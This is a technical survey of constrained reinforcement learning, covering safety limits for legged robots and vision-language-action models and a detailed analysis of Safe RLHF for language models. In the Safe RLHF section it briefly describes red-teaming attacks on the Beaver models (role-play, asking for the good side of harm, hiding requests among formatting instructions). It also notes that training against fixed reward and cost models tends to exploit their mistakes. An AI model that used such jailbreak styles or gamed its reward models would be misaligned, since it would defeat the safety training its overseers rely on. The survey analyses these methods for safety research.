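Kim and colleagues trained controllers for six models of quadruped and one biped, using three reward terms and eleven constraints. Six constraints limited how often something happened, such as a joint leaving its permitted range, and the other five limited an average, such as how fast the feet slid while touching the ground. For each constraint, the algorithm adds a term to the objective that falls steeply as the cost nears its limit. This barrier term works only while the cost is below the limit, so when the policy exceeds a limit, the algorithm temporarily raises that limit to just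 above the current cost. CPO would have been slower because its computing time grew with the number of constraints.

Two real quadrupeds, Raibo and Mini-cheetah, then walked over slippery hills, stairs and loose planks. In about 25 minutes of Raibo's sensor data, the costs were 0.007 for joint angle, 0.001 for joint speed and 0.002 for torque, against a limit of 0.025 for each. Each of the 12 joints contributes a twelfth of the cost, so the limit allows one joint to be out of range 30% of the time. The torque cost of 0.002 is equivalent to one joint exceeding its torque limit for about 36 seconds. Kim and colleagues could check only these three constraints on the robot, because its sensors do not measure the others directly.

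Chane-Sane and colleagues proposed a simpler method, constraints as terminations (CaT), which adds a few lines of code to PPO. Whenever the robot breaks a constraint, CaT multiplies the reward for the current step and all later steps by $1-\delta$. The value of $\delta$ grows with the size of the violation, up to a maximum that the designer sets. This maximum is 1 for collisions and hard impacts, and rises from 0.05 to 0.25 during training for most other constraints. The robot keeps moving after a violation, so it can learn to recover.

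However, the designer no longer sets a cost limit. In the fast/slow problem, the fast action would earn $1-\delta$ and the slow one 0.2. The agent would therefore always act fast if $\delta$ were below 0.8 and always act slowly if it were above, whereas the optimal policy mixes the two actions. CaT is more like a fixed penalty than a solution method for CMDPs, although it automatically rescales the violations as they shrink.

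The researchers tested CaT on Solo-12, a light quadruped that should not apply more than 3 newton metres of torque at any joint. It had to cross stairs, a slope and a platform about as high as its own body, while motion-capture cameras supplied the shape of the ground. The version with a reward for following speed commands exceeded the torque limit at one or more joints 0.5% of the time and crossed the obstacles in 79% of attempts. Another version, which also turned the speed command into a constraint, exceeded the limit 1.7% of the time but succeeded in 91% of attempts. The first version often would not climb the stairs sideways, so its lower rate of torque violations is probably partly due to not attempting the task.

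Both of these studies limited how often violations happen, not how bad the worst episodes are. Kim and Oh (2023), in *TRC*, limited the conditional value at risk (CVaR), which is the average cost of the worst episodes (in their case, the worst eighth). Their method extends CPO by estimating the variance of the cost as well as its mean. It assumes that costs are normally distributed, which makes the CVaR equal to the mean plus 1.65 standard deviations. Collision costs fit this assumption poorly. If one episode in ten ends in a crash that costs 100 and the rest cost nothing, the worst eighth averages 80, but the formula gives 59.

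After training in simulation, the policy drove a wheeled Jackal robot past obstacles ten times without a collision, whereas CPO's policy collided in four of its ten runs. A third method also had no collisions, but its reward was slightly negative. With only ten runs, a policy that had no collisions could still have a true collision rate of up to 26%, at the 95% confidence level. If the first two policies were equally safe, all four collisions would come from the same policy about 9% of the time. *Efficient Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Trust Region Conditional Value at Risk* (2023), by the same researchers, adapted the method to learn from stored data and again tested it in simulation and in the real world.

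### How much of a simulated limit carries over

The theorems about CMDPs apply to the transition rule that the agent trains on. Suppose that each step costs at most 1, and that in every state the simulator's probability for any set of next states is within ε of the real one. Then

$$J_c^{\text{real}}(\pi) \ \le\ J_c^{\text{sim}}(\pi) + \frac{\gamma\,\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

With γ = 0.99, keeping the excess below 1 requires an ε of about 0.0001. Nobody can show that a simulator is this accurate for a leg on wet grass. If the simulator is deterministic and its predictions are always slightly off, ε is 1 and the bound is useless. Like the bound behind CPO, it is usually far too pessimistic, so the evidence has to come from measurements.

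*Safe Execution of RL Policies via Acceleration-based CBF-QP Constraint Enforcement* (Muraccioli, Cariou and colleagues, 2026) gives the most direct comparison between simulation and a real robot. The researchers ran a CaT walking policy on a Unitree H1 humanoid for about a minute in each setting. Although its training had included the torque limits, the policy exceeded them 3.1 times per second in simulation and 9.0 times per second on the robot. The robot's official model was wrong by more than 8 kilograms, over a tenth of the robot's weight. The researchers had corrected it by hand for training, but the corrected model was still not exact.

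The trials report violations in different units, so they do not show which method is safest:

| Robot | Method | Limit | Result on the robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sawyer arm | Lagrangian, one λ per state | cube visible 95% of the time | estimated visibility at the limit |
| Raibo | barrier for each constraint | 0.025 each for angle, speed and torque | 0.007, 0.001 and 0.002 |
| Solo-12 | CaT | 3 newton metres per joint | over the limit 0.5% or 1.7% of the time |
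| Jackal | trust region with CVaR | CVaR of 0.025 | CVaR of 0.024, no collisions in 10 runs |
| Unitree H1 | CaT | joint angles, torques, ankle collisions | 9.0 violations per second |

Some constraint costs can be lower on a real robot than in simulation. Raibo's costs for joint angle and speed were 0.015 and 0.004 in simulation and lower outdoors, though its torque cost was higher outdoors. The comparison is rough because the terrain and commands differed. A safety margin probably helped, because Kim and colleagues' barrier begins to penalize the policy before the cost reaches the limit, and the simulated policy settled well below it. Another algorithm they tried settled exactly at the joint-angle limit of 0.025, which can be optimal in a CMDP but leaves no room for errors in the simulator.

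Researchers also try to account for those errors by varying the simulator. Kim and colleagues randomised friction, sensor noise, motor settings and delays so that the policy would work on many slightly different robots. An expected-cost constraint applies to the average over those robots. With a limit of 10, training would accept a policy with an expected cost of 5 on nine simulated robots out of ten and 55 on the tenth. If the real robot resembles the tenth, it will far exceed the limit.

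Another gap between training and use was that Raibo ran a "student" network instead of the constrained policy, its "teacher". The teacher received information available only in simulation, such as the exact friction and the terrain around each foot. The student had learned to imitate the teacher from ordinary sensor readings. Its training objective contained no constraints, so even a proof that the teacher satisfied its constraints would not have applied to the student.

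### Easier tuning

Kim and colleagues valued constraints mainly for saving engineering work. A legged robot's reward often has ten or more terms, and the team reports that balancing them can take months. The right weight on a torque penalty depends on every other weight, but an engineer can read the torque limit from the motor's specifications.

They illustrated the difference with a simulated robot that earned reward for moving forward with little torque. At first it bumped its own body, slid its feet and did not trot. Adding three constraints one at a time solved these problems in three training runs, while using penalties took nine. The engineer tried penalty weights of 1, 100 and 10,000 before the unwanted contacts stopped. A weight of 10,000 on sliding then made the robot worse at moving forward, so the engineer lowered it to 1,000. Adding a penalty for the wrong gait increased the sliding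 again. The example comes from the method's inventors, and better first guesses at the weights would have shortened the search.

Transferring the settings to another robot was a better test. Kim and colleagues tuned both approaches on Raibo and applied them to Anymal C, which weighs twice as much and has different legs. The constrained version still followed speed commands well, but the version with only rewards did not. Across all seven robots, they had to adjust just one reward weight. They also changed some limits, such as raising the permitted sliding speed from 0.2 to 0.5 metres per second for the biped Atlas, whose feet have a different shape.

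Bohez and colleagues found a similar advantage when they trained a simulated Minitaur quadruped to walk at a given speed with as little power as possible. For a target of 0.3 metres per second, the constrained policy walked 0.04 metres per second too fast and used 90 watts. With fixed weights on power, the robot either stood still or walked at least 0.06 metres per second too fast and used 155 watts or more. At 0.1 metres per second, however, one fixed weight led to lower power use than the constraint, though the robot walked slightly too slowly.

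Later work also favors constraints. *ECO* (2026) replaced several penalty terms for humanoid walking with an energy constraint and chose PPO-Lagrangian, which needed little tuning and converged better than the main alternative. *Latent Conditioned Loco-Manipulation Using Motion Priors* (2025) adopted CaT's stochastic terminations to avoid hard-to-tune penalties. *Exploring Constrained Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Quadrupedal Locomotion* (2024) compared five constrained algorithms. *Smoothness as a Constraint for Stable Humanoid Locomotion* (2026) credits this line of work with simpler training and better transfer to real robots.

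The constraints also change behaviour. When *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations* (2026) removed its soft constraints, the policy exceeded the knee torque limit 13.92% of the time instead of 0.006%. The comparison did not include carefully tuned penalties, which might have worked as well as the constraints.

Constrained training still requires some tuning. When Kim and colleagues made their barrier ten times steeper, the policy exceeded the 0.35 limit on unwanted body movement, reaching 0.45. *Smoothness as a Constraint for Stable Humanoid Locomotion* warns that settings that work for quadrupeds often make humanoids too cautious or prevent training from converging. It calls constrained training on humanoid hardware an open challenge, although its own policy, trained with limits on jerky movement at each step, enabled a real Unitree G1 to walk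 over varied terrain.

### Correcting actions at run time

Engineers can also check each command just before the robot carries it out. A shield replaces an unsafe action with a safe one. A safety layer looks for the closest action that meets the limits. Both aim for the strictest guarantee, that the limits hold at every step of every episode, and both need a way to predict an action's effects.

Muraccioli and colleagues built a safety layer from control barrier functions. A barrier function $h$ is positive while the robot is safe and zero at the limit. For a joint with speed $v$ and maximum speed $v_{\max}$, it is $h = v_{\max} - v$. The layer requires that $h$ never shrink faster than the rate $k h$, where the engineer chooses $k$. For the joint's acceleration $a$, this means

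$$a \le k\,(v_{\max} - v).$$

With $k$ = 10 per second, a joint that is 2 radians per second below its maximum speed may accelerate at up to 20 radians per second squared, but at 0.1 below, it may accelerate at no more than 1. The gap between its speed and the maximum can shrink but never reaches zero. Limits on position work similarly but also take speed into account, because a moving joint needs room to stop. With the same $k$ and the paper's fastest setting without overshoot, a joint that is 0.1 radians from its end stop and moving towards it at 0.5 radians per second must already be braking.

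In each control cycle, 400 times a second on the H1, the program solves a small optimisation problem to find the accelerations that satisfy every barrier and torque limit while changing the policy's command as little as possible. The calculation requires the robot's mass distribution, the forces between its moving parts, gravity and the external forces on it, whereas CMDP training needs only samples from a simulator.

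If the model is exact and the problem always has a solution, a robot that starts within the limits stays within them. Muraccioli and colleagues also worked out that if the real acceleration differs from the predicted one by at most $e$, the joint can exceed its speed limit by at most $e/k$. With $k$ = 10, an error of 5 radians per second squared gives an excess of up to 0.5 radians per second. A larger $k$ reduces this excess but lets the joint approach its limit faster.

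The H1 trial combined both approaches, with CaT for training and the safety layer at run time. The policy alone had 10.04 violations per second on the robot, including violations of joint speed limits, which CaT had not enforced. The best version of the layer reduced this to 0.80, and in simulation it removed every violation. Most of the improvement on the robot came from torque violations, which fell from 8.97 per second to zero. A simple cap on each motor's torque would presumably have done the same. The layer depends on the model to enforce the speed limits, and violations of those fell only from 1.05 to 0.80 per second. A second version of the layer raised them to 1.32.

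The layer helped more with the limits that a torque cap cannot enforce. In 200 simulated trials with aggressive speed commands, every run without the layer ended at a joint limit or in a collision between body parts, with or without a torque cap. With the layer, every run ended in a fall, which the constraints did not cover, and the median run length rose from 2.6 to 3.1 seconds. In the simulations in *Constraint-Enhanced Reinforcement Learning Based on Dynamic Decoupled Spherical Radial Squashing* (2026), all the constrained methods had zero violations because a layer enforced the limits directly, yet one of them fell in 70% of episodes on rough ground.

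Sometimes no action satisfies all the limits. On uneven simulated terrain, Muraccioli and colleagues' optimisation problem had no solution in about 5% of cases for one version of the layer and 11% for the other. The program then either damped the joints' motion or returned to the policy's command with a cap on torque. The guarantee does not apply at those moments, which may be the most dangerous ones.

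Training and run-time correction can still complement each other, because a policy that mostly respects the limits needs fewer corrections, and engineers can add new limits to the layer without retraining. But a policy trained without the corrections may respond badly to them. Muraccioli and colleagues left training with the layer to future work, noting that the layer could restrict exploration if introduced early and have little effect if introduced late. In *Whole-Body Constrained Learning for Legged Locomotion via Hierarchical Optimization*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) built a model-based controller that can impose hard and soft limits during training or deployment. They tested the resulting policy on a six-legged robot on snowy slopes and stairs.

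### Robots that follow written instructions

A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a network that receives camera images and a written instruction and outputs a robot's movements. In *SafeVLA*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) applied constrained reinforcement learning to these models. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) describes the training problem as a standard CMDP with a separate limit for each safety cost. Zhang and colleagues also provoked many kinds of unsafe behaviour, because a policy learns to avoid only the dangers that produce costs in training.

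These costs are harder to define than a torque limit, because a sensor can measure torque, but a person or a model has to judge from an image whether a knife is too close to a hand. *ShieldVLA* (2026) uses a vision-language model that scores scenes according to a written rubric. *SafeDojo* (2026) uses a world model, a network that predicts future video and the safety costs of the robot's planned actions.

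*ShieldVLA* criticises Lagrangian training for leaving some violations or making the robot too cautious. Its alternative borrows from reachability analysis, which identifies the states from which a robot can still avoid failure. Training maximises reward in those states and teaches the robot to recover near unsafe ones. Across five navigation and manipulation benchmarks, the method reduced total safety cost by 57% on average compared with SafeVLA and raised the success rate by 0.13. An exact reachability calculation would give a guarantee for each state, but ShieldVLA uses a network that learns an approximation from images.

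*VLSA* (2025) argues that reinforcement learning usually treats safety as a penalty rather than a hard limit, so it adds a constraint layer at run time without retraining the model. Such a layer can use the robot's own sensors to limit joint angles. Its guarantee that the hand will stay away from a glass also depends on the vision system, because the layer places no barrier around a glass that the system fails to detect.

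## Safe RLHF: a learned cost and an adjustable weight

Most of the constraints on robots concerned things that a sensor can measure. Nobody can write a formula for whether an answer is harmful, so the cost in a language model's constraint has to come from human judgements. Ray and colleagues had suggested learning costs this way in response to the objection that constraints merely move the problem of specifying goals. They also conjectured that separating what an agent should do from what it must not do would make safety requirements easier to learn, because algorithms that exploit a problem's structure tend to need less data.

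*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2024), from a team at Peking University, applies the idea to language models by combining safe reinforcement learning with RLHF. The team believes it was the first to do so, and released the work as a preprint in October 2023. People judge the helpfulness and the harmlessness of answers separately. The team trains a reward model on the helpfulness judgements and a cost model on the harmlessness judgements, and a Lagrange multiplier sets the balance between the two scores during training.

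### Separate labels

In ordinary RLHF, annotators choose the better of two answers overall. If the user has asked for help with a crime, each annotator has to decide privately how to weigh helpfulness against harm. *BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023), an earlier dataset from the same group, gives the example of a request for instructions to make methamphetamine. A detailed, accurate recipe would rank as both very helpful and extremely harmful.

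Dai and colleagues used the two-stage annotation procedure from BeaverTails. An annotator first checks the question and answer together against 14 categories of harm, such as hate speech, privacy violation and self-harm, and labels the answer safe only if it poses no risk in any category. The annotator then ranks the answers to each prompt twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. Under the BeaverTails rules, a safe answer always ranks as less harmful than an unsafe one, so the harmlessness ranking cannot contradict the safety labels.

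To test the benefit of asking about helpfulness and safety separately, the researchers had annotators give a single overall preference for the answers from the first round of training. Annotators agreed with each other 61.65% of the time on the overall preference, compared with 69.00% on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety. In spot checks, the researchers agreed with at least 90% of the separate judgements but fewer than 80% of the overall ones.

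The improvement may depend on the data. The larger version of BeaverTails also used separate rankings, but its annotators agreed on only 62.39% of helpfulness comparisons and 60.91% of harmlessness comparisons, about the same as for the overall preference in the later experiment. They agreed more often, 81.68% of the time, on whether an answer was safe.

### A cost with a zero point

The reward model learns from comparisons in the standard way. It gives each answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ a score $R(x,y)$, and the predicted probability that people prefer $y_1$ to $y_2$ is $\sigma(R(x,y_1) - R(x,y_2))$, where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. Adding 10 to every score therefore changes none of the predictions. This doesn't matter for a reward, which training only tries to increase, but a limit on the cost is meaningful only if the cost scores have a fixed zero.

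The safety labels supply the zero. Let $y_+$ be the answer that the annotator ranked as more harmful and $y_-$ the other one, and let $s$ be +1 for an answer labelled unsafe and −1 for one labelled safe. The cost model $C$ learns by minimising

$$\mathcal{L}_C = -\mathbb{E}\Big[\ln\sigma\big(C(x,y_+)-C(x,y_-)\big) + \ln\sigma\big(s_+C(x,y_+)\big) + \ln\sigma\big(s_-C(x,y_-)\big)\Big].$$

The first term is smaller when the two costs are in the right order, and the other two are smaller when unsafe answers have positive costs and safe ones have negative costs. Suppose that $y_+$ is unsafe and $y_-$ is safe. Costs of 2 and −1 give a loss of 0.05 + 0.13 + 0.31 = 0.49. Adding 3 to both costs leaves the first term at 0.05, but the safe answer now has a cost of 2, so its term rises to 2.13 and the total loss to 2.18.

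Dai and colleagues interpret an answer's cost $C$ by comparing the answer with an imagined one on the boundary between safe and unsafe, which has a cost of 0. The predicted probability that people would judge the answer more harmful than the imagined one is $\sigma(C)$, which is 88% for a cost of 2 and 5% for a cost of −3.

They also trained a model on the first round's harmlessness rankings alone. It predicted the safety labels with 55.4% accuracy, compared with 95.6% for the full cost model, and the rankings with 69.5% accuracy, compared with 74.5%. Poor accuracy on the labels was to be expected, since rankings don't determine where zero falls among the scores. But the scores of safe and unsafe answers also overlapped so much that no other threshold would have separated them.

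### From every answer to the average answer

Dai and colleagues begin with a strict requirement. They want to maximise expected reward subject to $C(x,y) \le 0$ for every prompt and every answer that the model gives. This is the strongest kind of constraint, one that no single episode may break. They then say that guaranteeing safety for all possible answers is not straightforward with reinforcement learning, and replace the requirement with a limit on the average:

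$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}\big[R(x,y)\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\big[C(x,y)\big] \le d.$$

The paper defines $d$ with the opposite sign, so its $d = 3$ is a limit of −3 here. The new problem constrains expected cost, as a standard CMDP does, so very safe answers can offset harmful ones.

The strict version is practically impossible for a language model to satisfy. The model writes by drawing one token (a word or part of a word) at a time from a set of probabilities, none of which is exactly zero, so it can produce any text with some tiny probability. If the cost model gives even one possible answer a positive cost, no setting of the network's weights meets the requirement, and the multiplier on that answer would grow forever.

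An intermediate option would be a separate λ for each prompt, much as Bohez and colleagues had used a separate λ for each state. Safe RLHF uses one λ for all prompts and compensates with a safety margin, lowering the limit from 0 in the first round to −3 in the next two. Dai and colleagues describe the limit as a control on the probability of harmful answers, but an average cost does not determine that probability.

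Later papers often leave out the strict version. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) and *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) both present the limit on average cost as Safe RLHF's original problem.

### Two losses and one multiplier

The training itself is a Lagrangian version of PPO. The language model answers a batch of prompts, and the reward and cost models score each finished answer. The program computes one PPO loss from the rewards, $\mathcal{L}_R$, and another from the costs, $\mathcal{L}_C^{\text{PPO}}$, and combines them:

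$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{1+\lambda}\Big[\mathcal{L}_R - \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_C^{\text{PPO}}\Big].$$

Each loss is defined with a minus sign, so reducing $\mathcal{L}$ raises the reward and lowers the cost. Dividing by $1+\lambda$ keeps the updates similar in size as λ changes. Reward and cost have equal weight at λ = 1, and cost has nine tenths of the total weight at λ = 9.

The program also subtracts the KL penalty from the reward and adds it to the cost. After the division, the combined penalty always has weight β, which was 0.1. The weight on the reward shrinks as λ grows, however, so the KL penalty counts ten times as much relative to the reward at λ = 9 as at λ = 0. A model far over its limit therefore also stays closer to the reference model. The preprint of *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) weighted the penalty by only β/2 in both the reward and the cost, which makes the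 combined weight 0.05. Both versions list β as 0.1 and report the same main results, so anyone repeating the experiment would have to check the code to find the right value.

A fourth ingredient is an ordinary supervised loss on the data used to train the starting model to follow instructions. This loss helps the model keep its general abilities. The team set its weight by hand, at 8, 2 and 1 in the three rounds, and λ is the only weight in the objective that adjusts automatically.

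PPO clips its objective so that an update gains nothing by changing a token's probability by more than about 10%. The paper's printed equations use the same clipping formula for the cost as for the reward, even though training tries to reduce the cost. With the sign reversed, the formula doesn't limit how far a probability can move in the direction that lowers the cost, and it stops correcting a probability that has moved far in the direction that raises the cost. Combining the reward and cost advantages before clipping would avoid both problems.

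After each round of sampling, the program updates λ by

$$\ln\lambda_{k+1} = \ln\lambda_k + \alpha\,\lambda_k\,(\bar C_k - d),$$

where $\bar C_k$ is a moving average of recent costs and α is a learning rate. Take the limit of −3 and the learning rate of 0.04 from the later rounds, and suppose that λ is 1 and the average cost is −2. The cost is 1 over the limit, so ln λ rises from 0 to 0.04 and λ rises to about 1.04. With an average cost of −4, λ would fall to about 0.96.

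Updating the logarithm keeps λ positive without a separate rule, but it also makes each change in λ depend strongly on its current value. When the cost is 1 over the limit, the standard update would add 0.04 to λ whatever its value. This update would raise λ from 0.1 to only 0.1004, but from 4 to 4.69. λ therefore rises slowly when violations resume after a long safe period, while a high λ can grow faster and faster. If the cost stayed 1 over the limit, λ would go from 1 to 4.4 in 20 updates, reach 18 after 25, and pass 170 two updates later. Dividing by $1+\lambda$ limits the effect of this growth, because an enormous λ means only that the model trains almost entirely on the cost.

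The paper contains no theorem about the outcome of this process. It relies on the general theory to justify using the Lagrangian method and on experiments to support the result.

### Nearly a one-step problem

Writing an answer is formally a sequence of decisions, where the state is the prompt and the text so far, and the action is the next token. But the cost model scores only the finished answer, so every token before the last has a cost of zero. The next prompt comes from a fixed collection and doesn't depend on the previous answer. If we treat the whole answer as a single action, this is the fast/slow problem with thousands of starting states and a vast number of actions.

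Much of the theory of CMDPs is unnecessary when there is only one decision. Costs do not accumulate over time, so they need no discounting. Expected reward and expected cost are linear in the answer probabilities, so the duality gap is zero without the change of variables to visit frequencies. The error term in CPO's bound contains a factor of γ, which is zero here, so CPO's surrogate cost would be exact apart from sampling error. Reinforcement learning still contributes at the token level, because PPO has to estimate which parts of an answer were responsible for its score.

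Safe RLHF also does not need a guarantee that every policy will be safe during learning, because a half-trained model's harmful answers go to annotators and scoring networks, not to users. A guarantee that assumes a safe starting policy would not have helped anyway, since the starting model gave harmful answers to more than half of the test prompts.

The unused theory would matter for harm that builds up over several steps. A user might ask for a dangerous recipe one innocent-looking ingredient at a time, or an answer might encourage the user to ask for something worse. Limiting the total cost of a conversation would require a state that includes the earlier turns, and training would need a model of how users respond. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that their method covers only single-turn conversations and leave longer ones to future work.

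### Three rounds of training

The team started from its own reproduction of Alpaca-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model made by training Meta's LLaMA to follow instructions. It chose this model partly because the model gave both harmful and harmless answers to the same prompt, which provided useful comparisons. In each round, the team generated answers with the latest model, had people annotate them, trained new reward and cost models, and ran the constrained training. The three rounds produced Beaver-v1, Beaver-v2 and Beaver-v3.

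Before the second and third rounds, researchers also red-teamed the latest model by attacking it and adding the prompts that worked to the training prompts. Some attacks used role-play, some asked for the good side of something harmful, and others hid the request among formatting instructions. When one prompt asked for a Python program to judge government officials by race, Beaver-v1 wrote it and Beaver-v3 refused.

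| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 5,318 | 4,893 | 5,550 |
| Prompts from red-teaming | 0 | 464 | 636 |
| Pairs of answers | 31,335 | 30,523 | 33,300 |
| Pairs with both answers unsafe | 44% | 21% | 6% |
| Cost limit | 0 | −3 | −3 |
| Starting λ | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Learning rate for λ | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

Annotation took about three weeks per round, including quality control, and cost around $70,000 in total. The team estimated that the training equipment cost another $120,000. The constrained training took only 10 to 20 hours per round on eight GPUs.

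On the team's test prompts, human annotators judged 53.08% of Alpaca-7B's answers harmful, but only 2.45% of Beaver-v3's. The team also had people and GPT-4 compare the models' answers in pairs and converted the results into Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players. Beaver-v3 scored 364 points higher than Alpaca-7B for helpfulness and 238 points higher for harmlessness in the human comparisons, and 245 and 268 points higher in GPT-4's. On the usual Elo scale, the human ratings imply that people would find Beaver-v3's answer more helpful about 89% of the time and less harmful about 80% of the time.

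The test prompts came from three sources: questions written for the 14 harm categories, public safety datasets, and a tenth of the prompts from each red-teaming phase. The 2.45% rate therefore applies to prompts mostly meant to provoke harm, not to ordinary use. Some of these test prompts also came from the same attackers who had supplied training prompts.

Long training against fixed reward and cost models tends to exploit those models' mistakes. The team therefore compared checkpoints from different points in each run, using human judgements on a small test set and automatic scores, and kept one that had learned enough without being overtrained. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) objects that guarantees for methods of this kind often fail to cover the last iterate. A checkpoint that people choose by its test results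 is even further from the policies that the theorems cover.

The evidence that λ enforced the cost limit comes mainly from the first round, where the published curves show the average cost falling below 0 and λ declining afterwards. For the later models, the team reported harm rates, Elo scores and plots of individual costs, but did not compare the average cost with the limit of −3.

### Which part made the difference

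The fall from 53.08% to 2.45% is the combined effect of the separate labels, the cost model, the adaptive λ, the red-teaming and three rounds of fresh data. To examine some of these components, Dai and colleagues trained alternative models and had GPT-4 judge how often each model's answers beat Alpaca-7B's.

| Alternative to Safe RLHF | Result |
|---|---|
| PPO on a single overall preference | clearly more helpful, but much smaller gain in harmlessness |
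| Fixed penalty of 0.01 or 0.5 | too much emphasis on helpfulness |
| Fixed penalty of 1 or 2 | smaller improvements than with Safe RLHF |
| Fixed penalty of 5, 10 or 100 | too much emphasis on harmlessness |
| Score of a safety classifier as the cost | much smaller gain in harmlessness |

Comparing Safe RLHF with training on a single overall preference does not isolate the effect of the separate labels, because the single-preference version also lacks the cost model and λ. A fixed penalty is a fairer test of the adaptive λ, because it keeps the separate labels and both models. The classifier comparison concerns the harmlessness rankings. A classifier learns only whether an answer is safe, while the rankings also teach the cost model which of two unsafe answers is worse.

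The adaptive λ's advantage over all seven fixed penalties is not easy to explain. Because of the KL penalty, each fixed weight has a single best policy, and at the right weight this policy solves the constrained problem. In the fast/slow problem with an entropy bonus, for example, a constant weight of 0.91 gives the correct mix. With complete training, an adaptive λ should therefore only match the best fixed weight.

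One possible reason is that the right weight lay between two of those tested, such as 2 and 5. Another is that training stops well before it converges, so a model trained with a changing λ can differ from one trained with a constant weight. The KL penalty may also have differed. If the runs with fixed weights did not divide by one plus the weight, a weight of 100 would have made a KL penalty of 0.1 almost irrelevant.

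The adaptive λ removes the need to search for a weight, a search that took seven training runs and did not find one that worked as well. The team still had to choose the limit, the starting λ and its learning rate, and changed all three after the first round.

No experiment isolates the effect of red-teaming, which Dai and colleagues credit with making the later models more harmless. Red-team prompts made up about a tenth of the prompts in the second and third rounds. The limit also fell from 0 to −3 when red-teaming began, and each round used new annotations and a newly trained cost model. Repeating the three rounds without red-team prompts would have measured their contribution, and running them with a fixed penalty would have shown how much the final result depended on adjusting λ.

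### Images as well as text

The same group later applied the method to models that answer questions about pictures. Ji, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Safe RLHF-V*, found that safe-or-unsafe labels were inconsistent for images because annotators focused on different parts of the same picture. They added three grades of severity (minor, moderate and severe) and built a dataset of about 32,000 prompts with separate preferences for helpfulness and safety.

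Training was also less stable than with text. Ordinary updates of λ could make the model collapse, so the researchers capped λ. But if meeting the limit requires a larger λ than the cap allows, the method becomes a fixed penalty at the cap, and the cost can stay over the limit. In the published training run, λ rose quickly to the cap and stayed there while the cost fell, then oscillated, and finally declined to zero as the cost settled.

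The paper states its objective as a limit on every answer, in the same form as the strict requirement in the original Safe RLHF paper. The next equation is the Lagrangian with a single multiplier on an aggregate cost. The paper does not mention that this replaces the limit on every answer with a limit on the aggregate.

GPT-4o compared each trained model's answers with those of the same model before training, so a win rate of 0.5 means no change. The reported improvements of 34.2% in safety and 34.3% in helpfulness are relative to that 0.5 and correspond to win rates of about 0.67. Safe RLHF-V improved both qualities for all three models on all five test sets. However, with LLaVA-1.5-7B on the team's own test set, PPO trained only on safety preferences had a safety win rate of 0.957, compared with 0.579 for Safe RLHF-V. Win rates do not show whether the average cost ended up within its limit.

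This test of λ was more informative than the original paper's because it also varied the starting value of the adaptive version. With a fixed weight, the results depended heavily on the value chosen, and at the extremes the model produced gibberish. With an adaptive λ, the win rates for helpfulness and safety both ended near 70% wherever λ started. This supports using an adaptive λ to avoid tuning, which is also what engineers valued most about constraints on robots.

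Another experiment is relevant to Ray and colleagues' conjecture that separate constraints would make safety easier to learn. With 5,000 comparisons, the reward model predicted 82.2% of helpfulness preferences correctly, but the cost model predicted only 54.5% of safety preferences, little better than guessing. With 30,000 comparisons, the figures were 86.3% and 80.4%. Safety was therefore harder to learn than helpfulness from few examples. This does not refute the conjecture, because the experiment did not include a model that learned both helpfulness and safety from a single preference.

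Ji and colleagues also built Beaver-Guard-V, a separate model that serves as a counterpart to the safety layers on robots. It checks prompts and answers while the system is in use, and has the system write a new answer when it detects harm. Up to five rounds of checking improved safety by 40.9% on average without changing the underlying model. Like a robot's safety layer, it depends on what it can detect, and in one test it flagged 20% of the safe cases as harmful.

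### Tests by other groups

Dai and colleagues released their code and the data from all three rounds so that others could check the results. No outside group appears to have repeated the whole procedure, including new annotations and three rounds of training. The same team used the Lagrangian version of PPO again with a later dataset, *PKU-SafeRLHF* (2024), but that is not an independent test.

The best outside evidence concerns the finished model. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) used GPT-4 to rate the helpfulness and harmlessness of several models' responses to prompts from the Peking team's dataset. Beaver-v3 did better than the paper's own methods, although it needed far more memory and computation. The researchers had an interest in their own methods winning, so this is good evidence that the released model is strong. It does not show that someone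 else could produce an equally strong model by following the recipe, or that λ was the reason for its strength.

*Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reused the objective, with an upper bound on λ, to test its own algorithm on a language model. The reward and cost came from the networks that the Peking team had released. Such an experiment can test an optimiser, but any mistakes in the original cost model carry over into the new language model's training.

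## Constrained training of language models with convergence proofs

Safe RLHF was introduced without a theorem about the model it produces. Several later methods have one, and most of these theorems rely on the KL penalty. With this penalty in the objective, each value of the Lagrange multiplier λ has exactly one optimal policy, given by a formula. Finding the right λ is then a smooth convex problem in one variable.

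### One best policy for each λ

With a KL penalty of weight β and a limit $d$ on the average cost, the Lagrangian is

$$L(\pi,\lambda) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\big[r - \lambda(c-d)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

For a fixed λ, the policy that maximises it is

$$\pi_\lambda(y|x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}{Z_\lambda(x)}\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)-\lambda c(x,y)}{\beta}\Big),$$

where $Z_\lambda(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. The policy takes the reference model's probability for each answer, raises it for reward and lowers it for cost. A smaller β makes this reweighting stronger. Putting the formula back into the Lagrangian gives the dual function:

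$$D(\lambda) = \beta\,\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\ln \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\exp\!\Big(\frac{r-\lambda c}{\beta}\Big)\Big] + \lambda d.$$

As before, its slope is $d$ minus the average cost of $\pi_\lambda$. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* also derives the function's curvature, which is the variance of the cost among answers to the same prompt, averaged over prompts and divided by β. Because a variance is never negative, the average cost never rises as λ increases, so a program can find λ by bisection, halving the search interval at each step.

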